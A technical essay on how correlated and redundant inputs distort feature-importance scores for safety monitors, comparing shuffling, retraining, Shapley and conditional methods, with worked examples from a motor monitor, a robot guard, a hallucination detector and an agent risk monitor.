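Without A, a retrained monitor explains 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the loss rises by only 0.009. Without B, it rises by 0.16. The vibration sensor ranks first under both kinds of ablation, and drop-and-retrain makes it look 17 times as important as either thermometer. But dropping both thermometers raises the loss by 0.37, which is more than twice the increase from dropping the vibration sensor and 20 times the sum of the increases from dropping each thermometer alone.

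### Where the numbers come from

Shuffling signal j replaces its value in each run with an unrelated value from the same distribution. The prediction then changes by the weight βⱼ times the difference between two independent draws, and that difference has a variance of 2 Var(Xⱼ). So the rise in loss is

permutation importance = 2βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ)

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves this for normally distributed data. It also proves a more general version for any model that adds up a separate function of each signal, where a signal's importance is twice the variance of its function. The factor of two explains why shuffling the vibration sensor raises the error by 0.32, while deleting it raises the error by only 0.16. Shuffling does more damage because it gives the monitor misleading readings, whereas deletion only removes information.

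When the designer drops the signal and retrains, the new monitor can reconstruct part of it from the others. It loses only the part they cannot predict:

retraining loss = βⱼ² × (variance of Xⱼ that the other signals leave unexplained)

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) gives this formula for the linear model. For two signals, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between them, it becomes β₁²(1 − ρ²)σ². *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) uses this expression as the correct answer in its simulations. For thermometer A, the unexplained variance is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the formula gives 0.308² × 0.0975 = 0.009.

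Correlation therefore lowers the retraining loss in two ways. The two thermometers share the weight that one would have had alone, and each can replace most of the other. Only the first effect changes the shuffling results, so they are less extreme for the thermometers.

The ranking also reverses when the two thermometers are only moderately correlated, as many signals in a real monitor are. If each thermometer's covariance with the label stays at 0.6, the vibration sensor's stays at 0.4, and the thermometers have a correlation of c, the retraining loss for either thermometer is 0.36(1 − c)/(1 + c). This falls below the vibration sensor's 0.16 once c exceeds 0.38. Either thermometer's permutation importance, 0.72/(1 + c)², falls below the vibration sensor's 0.32 once c exceeds 0.5.

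These formulas are for squared error. If the loss counts misclassifications, shuffling a signal matters only when it changes the predicted class, and Gregorutti and colleagues found no equally simple formula. They recover the same formula for monitors that add up contributions to the log-odds of failure, as logistic regression does, by measuring the squared change in the log-odds.

### What the small number answers

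The 0.009 correctly measures how much worse the monitor will be if the designer retrains it without this one thermometer. It doesn't show that the robot can do without both thermometers.

The permutation importance of 0.19 is closer to the damage done if thermometer A starts sending plausible but meaningless readings while the monitor is running. This damage is about 20 times as great as in the retrained case, because nobody has adjusted the weights.

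If the designer can keep only one signal, the ablation ranking leads to the wrong choice, because the vibration sensor ranks first but explains only 0.16, while a thermometer explains 0.36. If the designer can keep two, the best pair is one thermometer and the vibration sensor, which together explain 0.52, and the top two signals in the ranking are such a pair. Scoring each signal alone would lead the designer to keep the two thermometers, which together explain only 0.37.

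### More copies, smaller scores

With more than two thermometers, the scores fall further. Gregorutti and colleagues consider p signals, each with covariance τ with the label and correlation c with every other. The permutation importance of each is

2·(τ / (1 − c + pc))²

With τ = 0.6 and c = 0.95, as for the thermometers, the numbers are:

| Number of thermometers | Shuffle one | Drop one and retrain | Drop all and retrain |
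|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.38 |

The information about temperature hardly changes from the first row to the last, but the importance of a single thermometer, measured by shuffling its readings, falls by a factor of about 90. A designer can easily create this kind of redundancy by accident, for example by including the average, maximum and latest value of the same quantity.

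Toloşi and Lengauer had seen both effects in experiments in 2011 and called them "correlation bias". According to Gregorutti and colleagues' summary of that work, a highly informative signal in a correlated group could score below a less informative one outside it, and the scores depended on the group's size.

The ranking is also unstable when data is limited. If the designer fits the monitor to the two thermometers and the vibration sensor using 200 runs, the standard error is about 0.16 for each thermometer's weight and 0.05 for the vibration sensor's. When one thermometer's weight is too high, the other's is usually too low by nearly the same amount. In about 57% of such samples, one thermometer, determined by chance, gets a larger weight than the vibration sensor and ranks above it in a shuffling test, while the other thermometer ranks last.

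Correlation can also raise a score. Suppose two signals have a correlation of −0.9 and each has a covariance of 0.2 with the label. Either one alone explains 0.04 of the label's variance, but together they explain 0.8. Dropping one lowers the explained variance by 0.76, and shuffling one raises the loss by 8, eight times the label's total variance. Gregorutti and colleagues call this surprising, but the high scores are right. Reversing the sign of one signal gives the earlier case of two thermometers and a label that depends on the difference between them.

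How a simulation introduces the correlation also matters. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann simulated a target as the sum of four signals plus a little noise, and gradually raised the correlation between the first two to 0.99. The weights stayed equal, so the first two signals covaried more with the target as the correlation rose. By the end, either one alone would explain about 66% of the target's variance, and either of the others about 17%. Yet dropping one of the first two and retraining a random forest hardly changed its error, so they ranked below the others. Shuffling ranked them above the others in the same forest, partly because it creates combinations of readings that never occur.

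### Recalculating after each removal

Backward elimination can avoid the reversal if the designer recalculates the scores after each removal. In the example with two thermometers and the vibration sensor, suppose the designer removes A first because it has one of the lowest scores. After retraining, A′ has a weight of 0.6 and a permutation importance of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for the vibration sensor. The designer therefore removes the vibration sensor next and keeps A′, the best single signal.

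Gregorutti and colleagues illustrate this with two highly correlated signals and four independent signals that are each slightly less informative. The initial ranking puts all four independent signals ahead of the correlated pair, so a designer who ranks the signals only once would place the most informative one fifth. If the designer recalculates the ranking after each removal, one of the pair is removed early and the other ends up first.

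In a simulated classification task, forests with only two signals left had an average error of 4.2% with a recalculated ranking and 23% without one. Ranking only once had worked better in an earlier comparison on real data by Svetnik and colleagues, so the advantage of recalculating may depend on the data.

Recalculation helps the designer find a small set, but the order of elimination is a poor ranking of all the signals. In the motor example, it puts one thermometer first and the other last, although they are equally informative.

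### Other remedies

The table below shows several other measures for the same motor, first with two thermometers and then with a third added. The vibration sensor scores 0.16 on every measure.

| Measure | Each of two thermometers | Each of three thermometers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value | 0.185 | 0.124 |
| Decorrelated importance | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| Retraining loss after first removing correlated signals | 0.36 | 0.36 |
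| Group ablation | 0.37 for the pair | 0.37 for all three |

Group ablation gives the clearest answer here if the designer groups the right signals. A group's score doesn't show which of its members matter. If the designer adds a random signal to the group of thermometers, the group still scores 0.37, and the random signal appears to contribute. Bigger groups also tend to score higher, because removing more signals can only take away information. The designer should choose the groups before seeing the scores, ideally by physical source.

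Automatic grouping can separate variables that are strongly related. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) compares two corrections for correlated variables on measurements of wheat seeds. One uses spectral clustering, which groups variables by similarity. It didn't group the seventh measurement with the first two, although they are strongly related, so the seventh measurement's importance stayed low. The other correction raised it substantially. Correlation is often a matter of degree, so any division into groups will separate some correlated variables.

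The result for a group also depends on how the designer shuffles it. If the designer shuffles the two thermometers together, so that each run receives both readings from the same other run, the loss rises by 0.74, more than twice the 0.32 for vibration. If the designer shuffles them separately, the loss rises by only 0.56, because separate shuffling breaks the agreement between the thermometers and their errors partly cancel.

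Scoring each signal alone takes little compute, and duplicates don't affect the scores. But it misses signals that work only in combination, such as the two coins, and it can give a high score to a decoy, such as the gauge on the robot's joint that picked up both forces.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To calculate them for a monitor, the designer adds the signals one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each signal improves the score. Thermometer A improves the explained variance by 0.36 if it is added before A′ and by 0.009 if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.185. The vibration sensor adds 0.16 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.16.

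The values add up to the total variance explained, 0.529, which makes them useful for dividing up credit. In this example, they rank each thermometer narrowly above the vibration sensor. Adding a spare thermometer reverses that ranking, because the three thermometers then share a total of 0.372 and each gets 0.124, less than the vibration sensor.

Verdinelli and Wasserman make the same objection with an extreme case. If the label depends on one signal with weight β, and the monitor reads d identical copies of it, each copy has a Shapley value of β²/d, so with enough copies each one looks unimportant. They also object that most of the smaller models in the average fit badly and are of no interest, and they see no clear reason why such models should affect a signal's importance. They acknowledge that Shapley values may have other advantages and that the question isn't settled.

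Whether the first objection matters depends on what the designer wants. A designer who wants to divide credit may well think that ten copies should each get a tenth of it. But to find out whether temperature matters, the designer has to add the copies' values together, which requires knowing which signals are copies.

The computation is also heavy. A single order of 40 signals takes 40 trainings, so averaging over 1,000 random orders takes about 40,000.

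### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose removing the effect of correlation from the definition of importance. Their measure estimates how much performance the monitor would lose without a signal if that signal were independent of all the others and the relationship between the signals and the label stayed the same. In a linear model, this equals βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ), half of the permutation importance.

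For the motor, this measure gives 0.095 for each thermometer and 0.16 for the vibration sensor, so the vibration sensor still ranks first. The measure prevents the thermometers from substituting for each other, but the regression has already divided the weight between them. The thermometers rank first only if the designer treats them as one group, which scores 0.37.

It is also hard to estimate. If two thermometers nearly always agree, the data contain almost no cases in which one reads hot and the other cold, yet the calculation depends on how dangerous such cases would be. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested their methods on four simulated examples with 10,000 cases each. Confidence intervals for the most general version contained the true value between 0% and 88% of the time, depending on the example and the learner. Versions that assumed a simpler relationship often did better, but none was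 reliable in every test.

One of their simpler versions first removes every other signal whose correlation with the signal of interest is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and then measures the retraining loss. It ranks the motor's signals correctly, with 0.36 for each thermometer and 0.16 for vibration, but gets the ranking wrong for the robot's joint. The decoy gauge has a correlation of 0.6 with each force, so the method removes both forces before testing the gauge, which then scores 0.72 against 0.5 for each force. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the method somewhat ad hoc and found its results disappointing.

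They later turned the idea that importance should not depend on correlation into a formal axiom. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that the axiom isn't always appropriate, because that depends on what someone thinks importance should capture. For example, an engineer deciding whether to remove a thermometer would have no use for a measure that ignores the other one.

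### Divided credit in a spacecraft competition

Another common measure, used with tree-based models, is gain, which adds up how much the splits on each signal reduce the training loss. Correlated signals can often be used for the same splits, so the gain tends to be divided between them.

A European Space Agency competition on predicting collisions between satellites and debris gives an example. In an analysis of models with 100 inputs, the latest risk estimate accounted for 29% of the gain and a related scaling factor for 23%. No other input accounted for more than 3.3%. The organisers warned that correlated inputs might split their relevance and so rank too low. Six of the top twenty inputs describe uncertainty about the debris's position or velocity. None of them exceeds 3.0%, but they add up to 10.4%, which would rank them third if they counted as one input.

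Gains can be added up in this way because they are shares of a total, but losses from separate ablations cannot, as the example of the two thermometers showed.

### Thirteen inputs for diagnosing faulty machines

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to find faulty components in datacentre machines. It is a diagnostic tool rather than a safety monitor, and it runs after a machine has gone offline. But the team tested its inputs by removing one type at a time, keeping only one type, and removing a large group.

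The most informative inputs are "symptoms", the results of diagnostic tests that engineers designed for the hardware. The others include sensor readings and error counts. On machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, the full model uses 13 types of input and has an F1 score of 0.969.

| Type of input | F1 with only this type | F1 without this type |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.970 | 0.927 |
| Bus connection errors | 0.573 | 0.968 to 0.970 |
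| Field diagnostics | 0.553 | 0.968 to 0.970 |
| Sensor readings | 0.465 | 0.968 to 0.970 |
| PCIe errors | 0.000 | 0.966 |

Bus errors alone give an F1 score of 0.573, yet removing them makes almost no difference. Wen and colleagues conclude that overlapping signals compensate when any one source other than symptoms is missing. The other two tests show more specifically that the symptoms compensate. Symptoms alone do as well as all 13 types, so they already cover what the other 12 provide, and those 12 don't need to compensate for one another.

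The 12 other types reach 0.927 without the symptoms, so they can replace most of the information the symptoms provide if the diagnostic tests are unavailable. A team that deleted all 12 because each had an ablation score near zero would lose this backup, and no evaluation on machines with complete data would reveal the loss.

On the TPU v7x, one of Google's own chips, the other inputs compensate much less for losing the symptoms. Removing the symptoms reduces F1 from 0.972 to 0.353, while removing any one of the five other common types leaves it between 0.971 and 0.975. A type of input that others can nearly replace on one platform can therefore be essential on another.

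PCIe errors, which concern the connections between components, have an F1 score of zero when used alone, but removing them lowers the full model's score more than removing any of the other 11 signals. The drop is only 0.003 and could be due to chance. However, these errors appear only on machines with that fault, so an average over all faults would hide even a large effect on a rare one. A safety monitor that reads a signal for one rare kind of failure needs a separate score for that failure.

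### An entropy score with an AUROC of 0.28

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector of hallucinations, answers in which a language model states something false. The detector uses 31 signals, most of which measure how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.812 over five random splits of the data.

Three entropy measures had the highest gain. Cluster entropy had 11.6% of the total, an entropy calculated from 20 sampled answers had 11.5%, and one based on a model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing had 7.1%. (The paper's text sometimes gives the 11.6% to the third measure, but its table gives it to cluster entropy.) When used alone to rank the answers, however, cluster entropy had an AUROC of 0.281, while the third measure had 0.595, the highest reported for any single signal.

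Cluster entropy is useful on its own, although Bera and colleagues conclude that the signals interact and that it becomes useful only in combination with others. Its AUROC of 0.281 means that a false answer usually had lower cluster entropy than a correct one. Reversing the sign gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.281 = 0.719, well above any other single signal in the comparison. A decision tree can split in either direction, so it would make good use of cluster entropy without any interaction.

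The single-signal tests used raw scores with no trained classifier, so nothing corrected the direction of cluster entropy. This exaggerates the benefit of combining signals. The detector's AUROC is about 0.22 higher than the best single signal's in the table, but only about 0.09 higher than cluster entropy's with the sign reversed. Interactions between signals may explain some of the remaining gain. To find out, the team could train a version whose trees each make only one split, which can add the signals' effects but can't model interactions.

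In a separate test, a detector with only four signals scored 0.780, compared with 0.789 for one with all 31. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between random splits (0.010), so most of the signals seem replaceable as a group, whatever their individual gains.

Why false answers should have lower entropy is less clear. One possibility is that the model repeats the same false answer consistently, which Bera and colleagues observed on questions that have no answer. Another is that cluster entropy partly identifies which dataset a question came from. The seven datasets have very different hallucination rates, from 27% to 85%. A detector that knew only the dataset, and gave every question in it that dataset's average rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.78. (This uses the sizes and rates listed for the seven datasets. The listed sizes add up to 6,017 questions, although the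 paper gives a total of 7,617.)

The team scaled each signal separately within each dataset, which removes differences in the averages but may leave other clues to which dataset an answer came from. For example, an entropy over five answers can take only seven values, and the scaling turns these into different numbers in each dataset, which a tree could learn to recognise. When the team trained and tested detectors within single datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, always below the combined figure. These detectors had less training data, so the comparison isn't exact. Calculating the AUROC of cluster entropy separately for each dataset would show how much of the 0.719 comes from detecting false answers and how much from recognising the dataset.

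## Shuffle, swap or retrain: how the method of removal changes the answer

The motor's monitor was a linear regression, which extends the same straight line to any readings, even ones that no motor produces. Random forests and neural networks have no such rule for unfamiliar inputs. If a designer shuffles one of two correlated signals, the score depends partly on how the monitor extrapolates to combinations of readings that never occur.

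### Two-step runs that last three hours

Suppose a monitor's inputs are the number of steps a software agent has taken and the time elapsed. Runs with more steps take longer, so the signals are correlated. Shuffling the times between runs gives some two-step runs a duration of three hours. The training data contain no runs like these, so training never corrected the monitor's predictions for them.

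When the correlation is strong, such cases make up much of the test. The motor's two thermometers have a correlation of 0.95, so the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. Shuffling one thermometer's readings raises that standard deviation to 1.41. In about half of the shuffled runs, the thermometers differ by more than 0.95, which happens in only about 3 of every 1,000 real runs.

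*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy input tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

A small forest shows how this distorts the scores. Suppose half of an agent's runs are short (two steps, five minutes) and half are long (200 steps, three hours). Short runs fail 10% of the time and long ones 50%, and only the number of steps affects failure. Steps and time separate the two groups equally well, so about half of the trees split on each. On real runs, all the trees make the same prediction. But on a two-step run that lasts three hours, about half predict 0.1 and the rest 0.5, so the forest's average is about 0.3.

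Shuffling the times creates such a contradiction in half of the runs and moves their predictions by 0.2, which raises the mean squared error by ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Shuffling the steps raises it by the same amount. With a forest that split only on steps, the increase would have been 0.08 for steps and zero for time. Time therefore scores as high as steps here only because the two are correlated.

*Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows this effect in forests trained on 200 cases. The label was one input plus a little noise, and a second input was strongly correlated with the first but had no influence on the label. Where there were data, the forests' predictions correctly followed the first input. In the empty corners, each tree averaged the labels from whichever end of the data its splits happened to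 reach, so the predictions varied with both inputs. A hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed with one another where there were data but diverged in the corners, and these fluctuations also make a useless input look important.

### How far correlated inputs rise in the ranking

Hooker and Mentch's main simulation has ten inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus slight noise. The first five inputs have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two inputs are either independent or related with a correlation parameter of 0.9, and the rest are always independent. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 cases. They then shuffled each input and averaged its rank over repeated simulations.

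With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With the correlation at 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the first two inputs above the other three with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked them correctly, so the error requires a flexible model as well as correlation.

More data corrects the ranking only when the correlation is weak. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weight of the correlated pair to 0.8, below the three inputs with a weight of 1, and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. With few cases, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above those three, but this effect disappeared in larger samples. With a strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important, fell as the data grew but never below 5. The correct rank is 4, because the pair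 ties with another input for third, fourth and fifth place.

### Shared credit and borrowed credit

Correlation lowered the thermometers' scores in the motor example, but it raises the scores of correlated inputs in these simulations. The motor example fixed how closely each thermometer tracked the danger, so the regression had to divide the weight between them. Hooker and Mentch instead fixed the weights. In a linear model, the shuffling score depends only on an input's weight and variance, so correlating the first two inputs did not change their correct scores, and the rise came from the forests and networks.

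Extrapolation explains much of that rise. Hooker and Mentch add that the correlation lines the cases up along a diagonal, which strengthens the pair's combined signal, so the forest splits on those two inputs more often.

Real monitors can have both problems at once. Two useful signals share credit, which lowers their scores, and extrapolation then raises the scores by an unknown amount. Hooker and colleagues treat the handling of correlation in a known, fixed formula as a matter of definition, where the right choice depends on the application. They treat the extra importance that appears when a forest replaces the formula as estimation error.

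This error can also mislead backward elimination. If extrapolation inflates the scores of two correlated signals, a designer may keep both and discard stronger ones. In the motor example, by contrast, low scores could lead a designer to drop both thermometers.

### Removing a signal without inventing impossible runs

Conditional permutation keeps the trained monitor and replaces the signal with values that fit the rest of the run. For thermometer A, the designer would:

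1. fit a model that predicts A from the other signals;
2. draw a new reading for each run from the range that this model considers plausible, given the run's other readings;
3. give the monitor the new reading along with the run's real values for everything else, and measure the rise in loss.

When the second thermometer reads hot in a run, that run receives another hot reading for A. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version of this method for random forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). It uses each tree's split points to group cases with similar values of the related inputs, then shuffles only within each group.

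The first step is difficult because a poor model of A produces unrealistic readings again, and a designer with 40 signals needs 40 such models. The method of Strobl and colleagues needs no separate models, but according to *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025), it works well up to about 500 cases and takes too much computation for large datasets.

The other approach is to train a new monitor, as drop-and-retrain does. Permute-and-retrain shuffles the signal in the training data so that it carries no information, then trains a new monitor on the result. The number of inputs stays the same, which makes the comparison with the original monitor fairer. Neither method tests a monitor on impossible runs, because the new monitor learns from the altered data.

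Retraining can still give unexpected results. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Mentch and Zhou showing that adding a shuffled, useless input can substantially improve predictions when the real signals are weak. They therefore regard replacing the signal with plausible values and then retraining as close to a gold standard.

For the motor's linear monitor, the rises in loss are:

| Method | Each thermometer | Vibration sensor | Extra work per signal |
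|---|---|---|---|
| Permute-and-predict | 0.19 | 0.32 | None |
| Conditional permutation | 0.018 | 0.32 | A model of the signal |
| Permute-and-retrain | 0.009 | 0.16 | A new monitor |
| Drop-and-retrain | 0.009 | 0.16 | A new monitor |
| Condition-and-retrain | 0.009 | 0.16 | Both |

The last four methods agree apart from a factor of two. Hooker and Mentch prove that this holds approximately for any linear regression, because all four measure only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. In their simulation, the four methods also ranked the inputs in the same order for random forests and neural networks.

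The alternatives to shuffling remove the extrapolation error but strengthen the effect of shared credit among correlated signals. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is group ablation, which means removing pairs of signals together and then retraining.

The choice of method also changes the ranking on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under permute-and-predict and low under permute-and-retrain, probably because the data also include a "feels-like" temperature. A designer who kept only the top inputs from the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, although the second ranking places the year above temperature.

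Researchers in image recognition had reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare methods for finding the pixels that matter to a classifier. They replaced the pixels each method rated most important with an average colour, trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy might have fallen only because the classifier had never seen images altered in this way. The same problem could arise when researchers set units inside a language model to zero. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

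### When retraining answers the wrong question

Retraining produces a different monitor, but an operator may need to know about the one now running. Hooker and colleagues accept this, and distinguish their aim of learning about the relationship in the data from a "model audit", which describes a fixed model as it is.

If a sensor fails in use, the monitor receives combinations of readings that are otherwise impossible, so permute-and-predict estimates the damage more closely than retraining does. Copying the expected fault, for example by freezing the sensor at its last value, is better still, because broken sensors seldom send a shuffled version of their normal readings.

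Conditional permutation suits an operator who wants to know how much the running monitor relies on a sensor while all the sensors are working. In the leak monitor, a useless term made thermometer A look important under shuffling. Conditional permutation gives A a score near zero because its new readings still agree with thermometer B's.

### Testing whether shuffling scores can be trusted

Conditional permutation and retraining both take more computation, so it would help to know when the cheap method is good enough. Foote and Krizanc's TRIP test measures how far a random forest extrapolates when the designer shuffles an input:

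1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This baseline input is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle one input. For each altered case, find the training cases that share its leaf, the end point it reaches in each tree, and calculate their average distance from it.
3. Do the same after shuffling only the baseline.
4. Compare the two distances case by case. To see what chance would produce, swap the two labels at random within pairs many times.

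A low p-value means that shuffling this input moves cases further from their training neighbours than shuffling the baseline does. In a simulation with 500 cases and eight inputs, two of them with a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for every independent input was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence when the two related inputs were the sine and cosine of the same angle. Their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would not have shown that they were related.

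Foote and Krizanc treat the ranking from conditional permutation as correct, and so overstate how much of the gap between it and shuffling comes from extrapolation. In their first simulation, the label is the plain sum of the inputs, and each correlated input has a variance of 1. Even with a perfect linear monitor, which extrapolates correctly, each correlated input would score 2 under shuffling and 2 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.875 under conditional permutation.

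Another of their simulations has two groups of three correlated inputs and two independent inputs. Conditional permutation ranked the independent inputs first, because no other input can replace them, and shuffling ranked them last. If the label is again the plain sum, all eight inputs have the same weight and shuffling would rank them equally in a perfect linear monitor, so their low ranking comes from the forest's errors.

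The test breaks down when there are many inputs. Distances between cases then become nearly equal, so the test can no longer distinguish shuffling a correlated input from shuffling the baseline. With up to 150 cases, the p-values rose steadily as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the inputs into a few components. They reduced 630 genes to seven components this way, and the test still showed signs of some extrapolation for three of them. For a monitor with hundreds of input signals, this would give the designer scores for combinations of signals instead of individual signals.

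### An index for redundant inputs

A different check is whether the scores stay the same when the designer duplicates a signal. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor counts as important. Their reliability index compares the importance scores for a case before and after a small, harmless change:

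reliability = 1 / (1 + average distance between the two sets of scores)

The index is 1 if the scores never change. It has separate versions for redundancy, noise in the inputs, retraining, and gradual change in the data or over time. For redundancy, the designer takes the scores of a monitor with two near-duplicate signals, deletes the duplicate's score, and compares the remaining scores with those obtained after merging the two signals into one.

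Suppose two identical thermometers each get a score of 0.3, and a merged thermometer would get 0.6. Deleting the duplicate's score leaves 0.3, so the distance from the merged score is 0.3 and the index is 1/(1 + 0.3) = 0.77. A method that gave the first thermometer 0.6 from the start would have an index of 1.

With an ordinary distance, the index depends on the units of the scores. In this example, multiplying every score by ten lowers the index to 0.25 without changing the ranking. A high value is also not evidence of accuracy, because a method that gave every signal the same fixed score would always get 1. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a supplement to tests of correctness. In their benchmark, methods based on gradients or Shapley values were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence did better. Some of those measures, such as mutual information, describe the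 data as a whole and don't explain individual predictions.

### A robot guard with two kinds of ablation

Published studies of monitors sometimes mix these methods. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks a robot's planned movements before the robot makes them. The robot's control model proposes 16 commands and generates rough video frames of what would happen. A small network, Safe-Guard, estimates the risk from the current camera views, the robot's joint positions (its state), the commands and the predicted frames. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats and plans again.

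Shan and colleagues tested the guard on 300 questions, 100 of them about hazardous plans. Its balanced accuracy was 94.2%. They then reported two kinds of ablation:

| Swapped at test time | Change in points | Removed, then retrained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned commands | −36.8 | Spatial layout of the views | −8.2 |
| Robot's state | −15.6 | Separate input for the state | −4.9 |
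| Imagined frames | −10.9 | Commands relative to the state | −3.9 |
| | | Training on individual commands | −2.5 |
| | | Summary unit for the whole plan | −1.6 |

Swapping is a form of permute-and-predict because it gives the guard a value from another case and leaves the guard unchanged. The number for the imagined frames is larger than the number for the layout of the camera views, but the harsher method could explain the difference, so comparing across the columns doesn't show which input matters more. Of the retrained changes, one removes a term from the training loss and another removes a unit that summarises the plan, so neither removes an input.

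The state appears in both columns, with a loss of 15.6 points when it is swapped and 4.9 when it is removed and the guard is retrained. Hooker and Mentch would predict part of this difference, because a swapped state conflicts with the camera views, while a retrained guard can learn to infer the robot's position from them. But the two tests also remove different things. The guard receives each command both as it stands and as a displacement from the current state. Removing the separate state input leaves information about the state in all 16 displacements, so the 4.9 points probably understate what the guard would lose without any information about the state.

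Swapping the commands can also change the right answer, because the commands are what the guard is judging. If dangerous commands replace safe ones and the guard raises an alarm, the test counts that alarm as an error. The drop to roughly 57% shows that the guard uses the commands, but the size of the drop has no clear meaning.

For the imagined frames, Shan and colleagues also retrained the guard, using a separate validation set. The frames added 4.8 points over the current views alone. The gain was 7.9 points for hazards in which an object slips or falls and 2.6 for collisions, which the planned positions often reveal without any video. In 400 simulated trials, hazards occurred in 10.8% with the full guard, 16.8% with a guard that had no imagined frames and 27.0% with no guard. These figures are a better guide to whether the frames are worth computing than the 10.9 points from swapping.

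### Removing an input that also defines the answer

In *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a monitor for language-model agents scored higher without one of its three inputs. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen (data exposure), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (tool escalation) and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into five risk levels, from safe to violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probability of moving from each level to any other in one step from recorded runs. The monitor intervenes when a violation within the next few steps becomes too likely.

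For the ablation, they measured how often the model correctly predicted the agent's next state:

| State used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three inputs | 74.0% |
| Without tool escalation | 72.4% |
| Without data exposure | 80.9% |

They attribute the rise to correlation, because agents that read sensitive data nearly always escalate their tools at about the same time. Redundancy could explain why accuracy didn't fall, but not why it rose by nearly seven points.

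A more likely cause is that removing data exposure made the prediction task easier. The rules that assign the risk levels use the same inputs as the model, and Dhodapkar and Pishori say that removing a dimension eliminates every rule that depends on it. The first eleven rules all use data exposure, and the twelfth labels everything else safe. If they had fixed exposure at its lowest value, every state would have been labelled safe and the accuracy would have been 100%. They don't say exactly how they collapsed the dimension, but any method would change what the model has to predict.

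The transition probabilities show how merging levels raises accuracy. From the mild level, an agent stays mild 74% of the time, moves to elevated 13% of the time and commits a violation 13% of the time. The best guess, "mild", is right 74% of the time. If a rule change merged mild and elevated, the best guess would be the merged level, which would be right 87% of the time without any new knowledge about the agent.

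The loss from removing tool escalation has the same flaw, because nine of the twelve rules use it. The loss is therefore weak evidence for Dhodapkar and Pishori's conclusion that tool escalation is the most informative input. A fairer test would calculate the risk levels from all three inputs, hide one input from the predictor only, and compare how many violations each version catches. Dhodapkar and Pishori keep data exposure in the monitor anyway, because without it the monitor couldn't distinguish running code on public data from running code with stolen passwords.

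### Learned weights that disagree with retraining

Retraining once per signal takes a lot of computation, so some designers try to read importance from the monitor's weights. They add a gate, a small network that multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1, which is learned along with the rest of the monitor. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) compares gates with drop-and-retrain. The network in the study estimates four properties of a simulated patch of brain tissue from seven summaries of its simulated electrical activity, and is not a safety monitor.

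The comparison was repeated with nine random seeds. An input's importance according to the gate was its gate weight times its size. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal, averaged −0.61 when each input had its own independent weight and −0.56 when the weights had to add up to 1.

| Input | Fall in R² without it | Rank by retraining | Rank by independent gate |
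|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 |

The gated network with independent weights performed about as well as the network without a gate, with an R² of 0.792 against 0.791. When Deshmukh and colleagues used the gate's weights alone, ignoring the size of the inputs, the correlations stayed negative but weakened to −0.30 and −0.21.

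They don't establish what the gate was tracking. One reason to distrust any gate is that later layers can undo its scaling. If a gate multiplies an input by 0.1 and a later layer multiplies it by 10, the input is unchanged, so a low gate weight doesn't necessarily mean that the network ignores the input.

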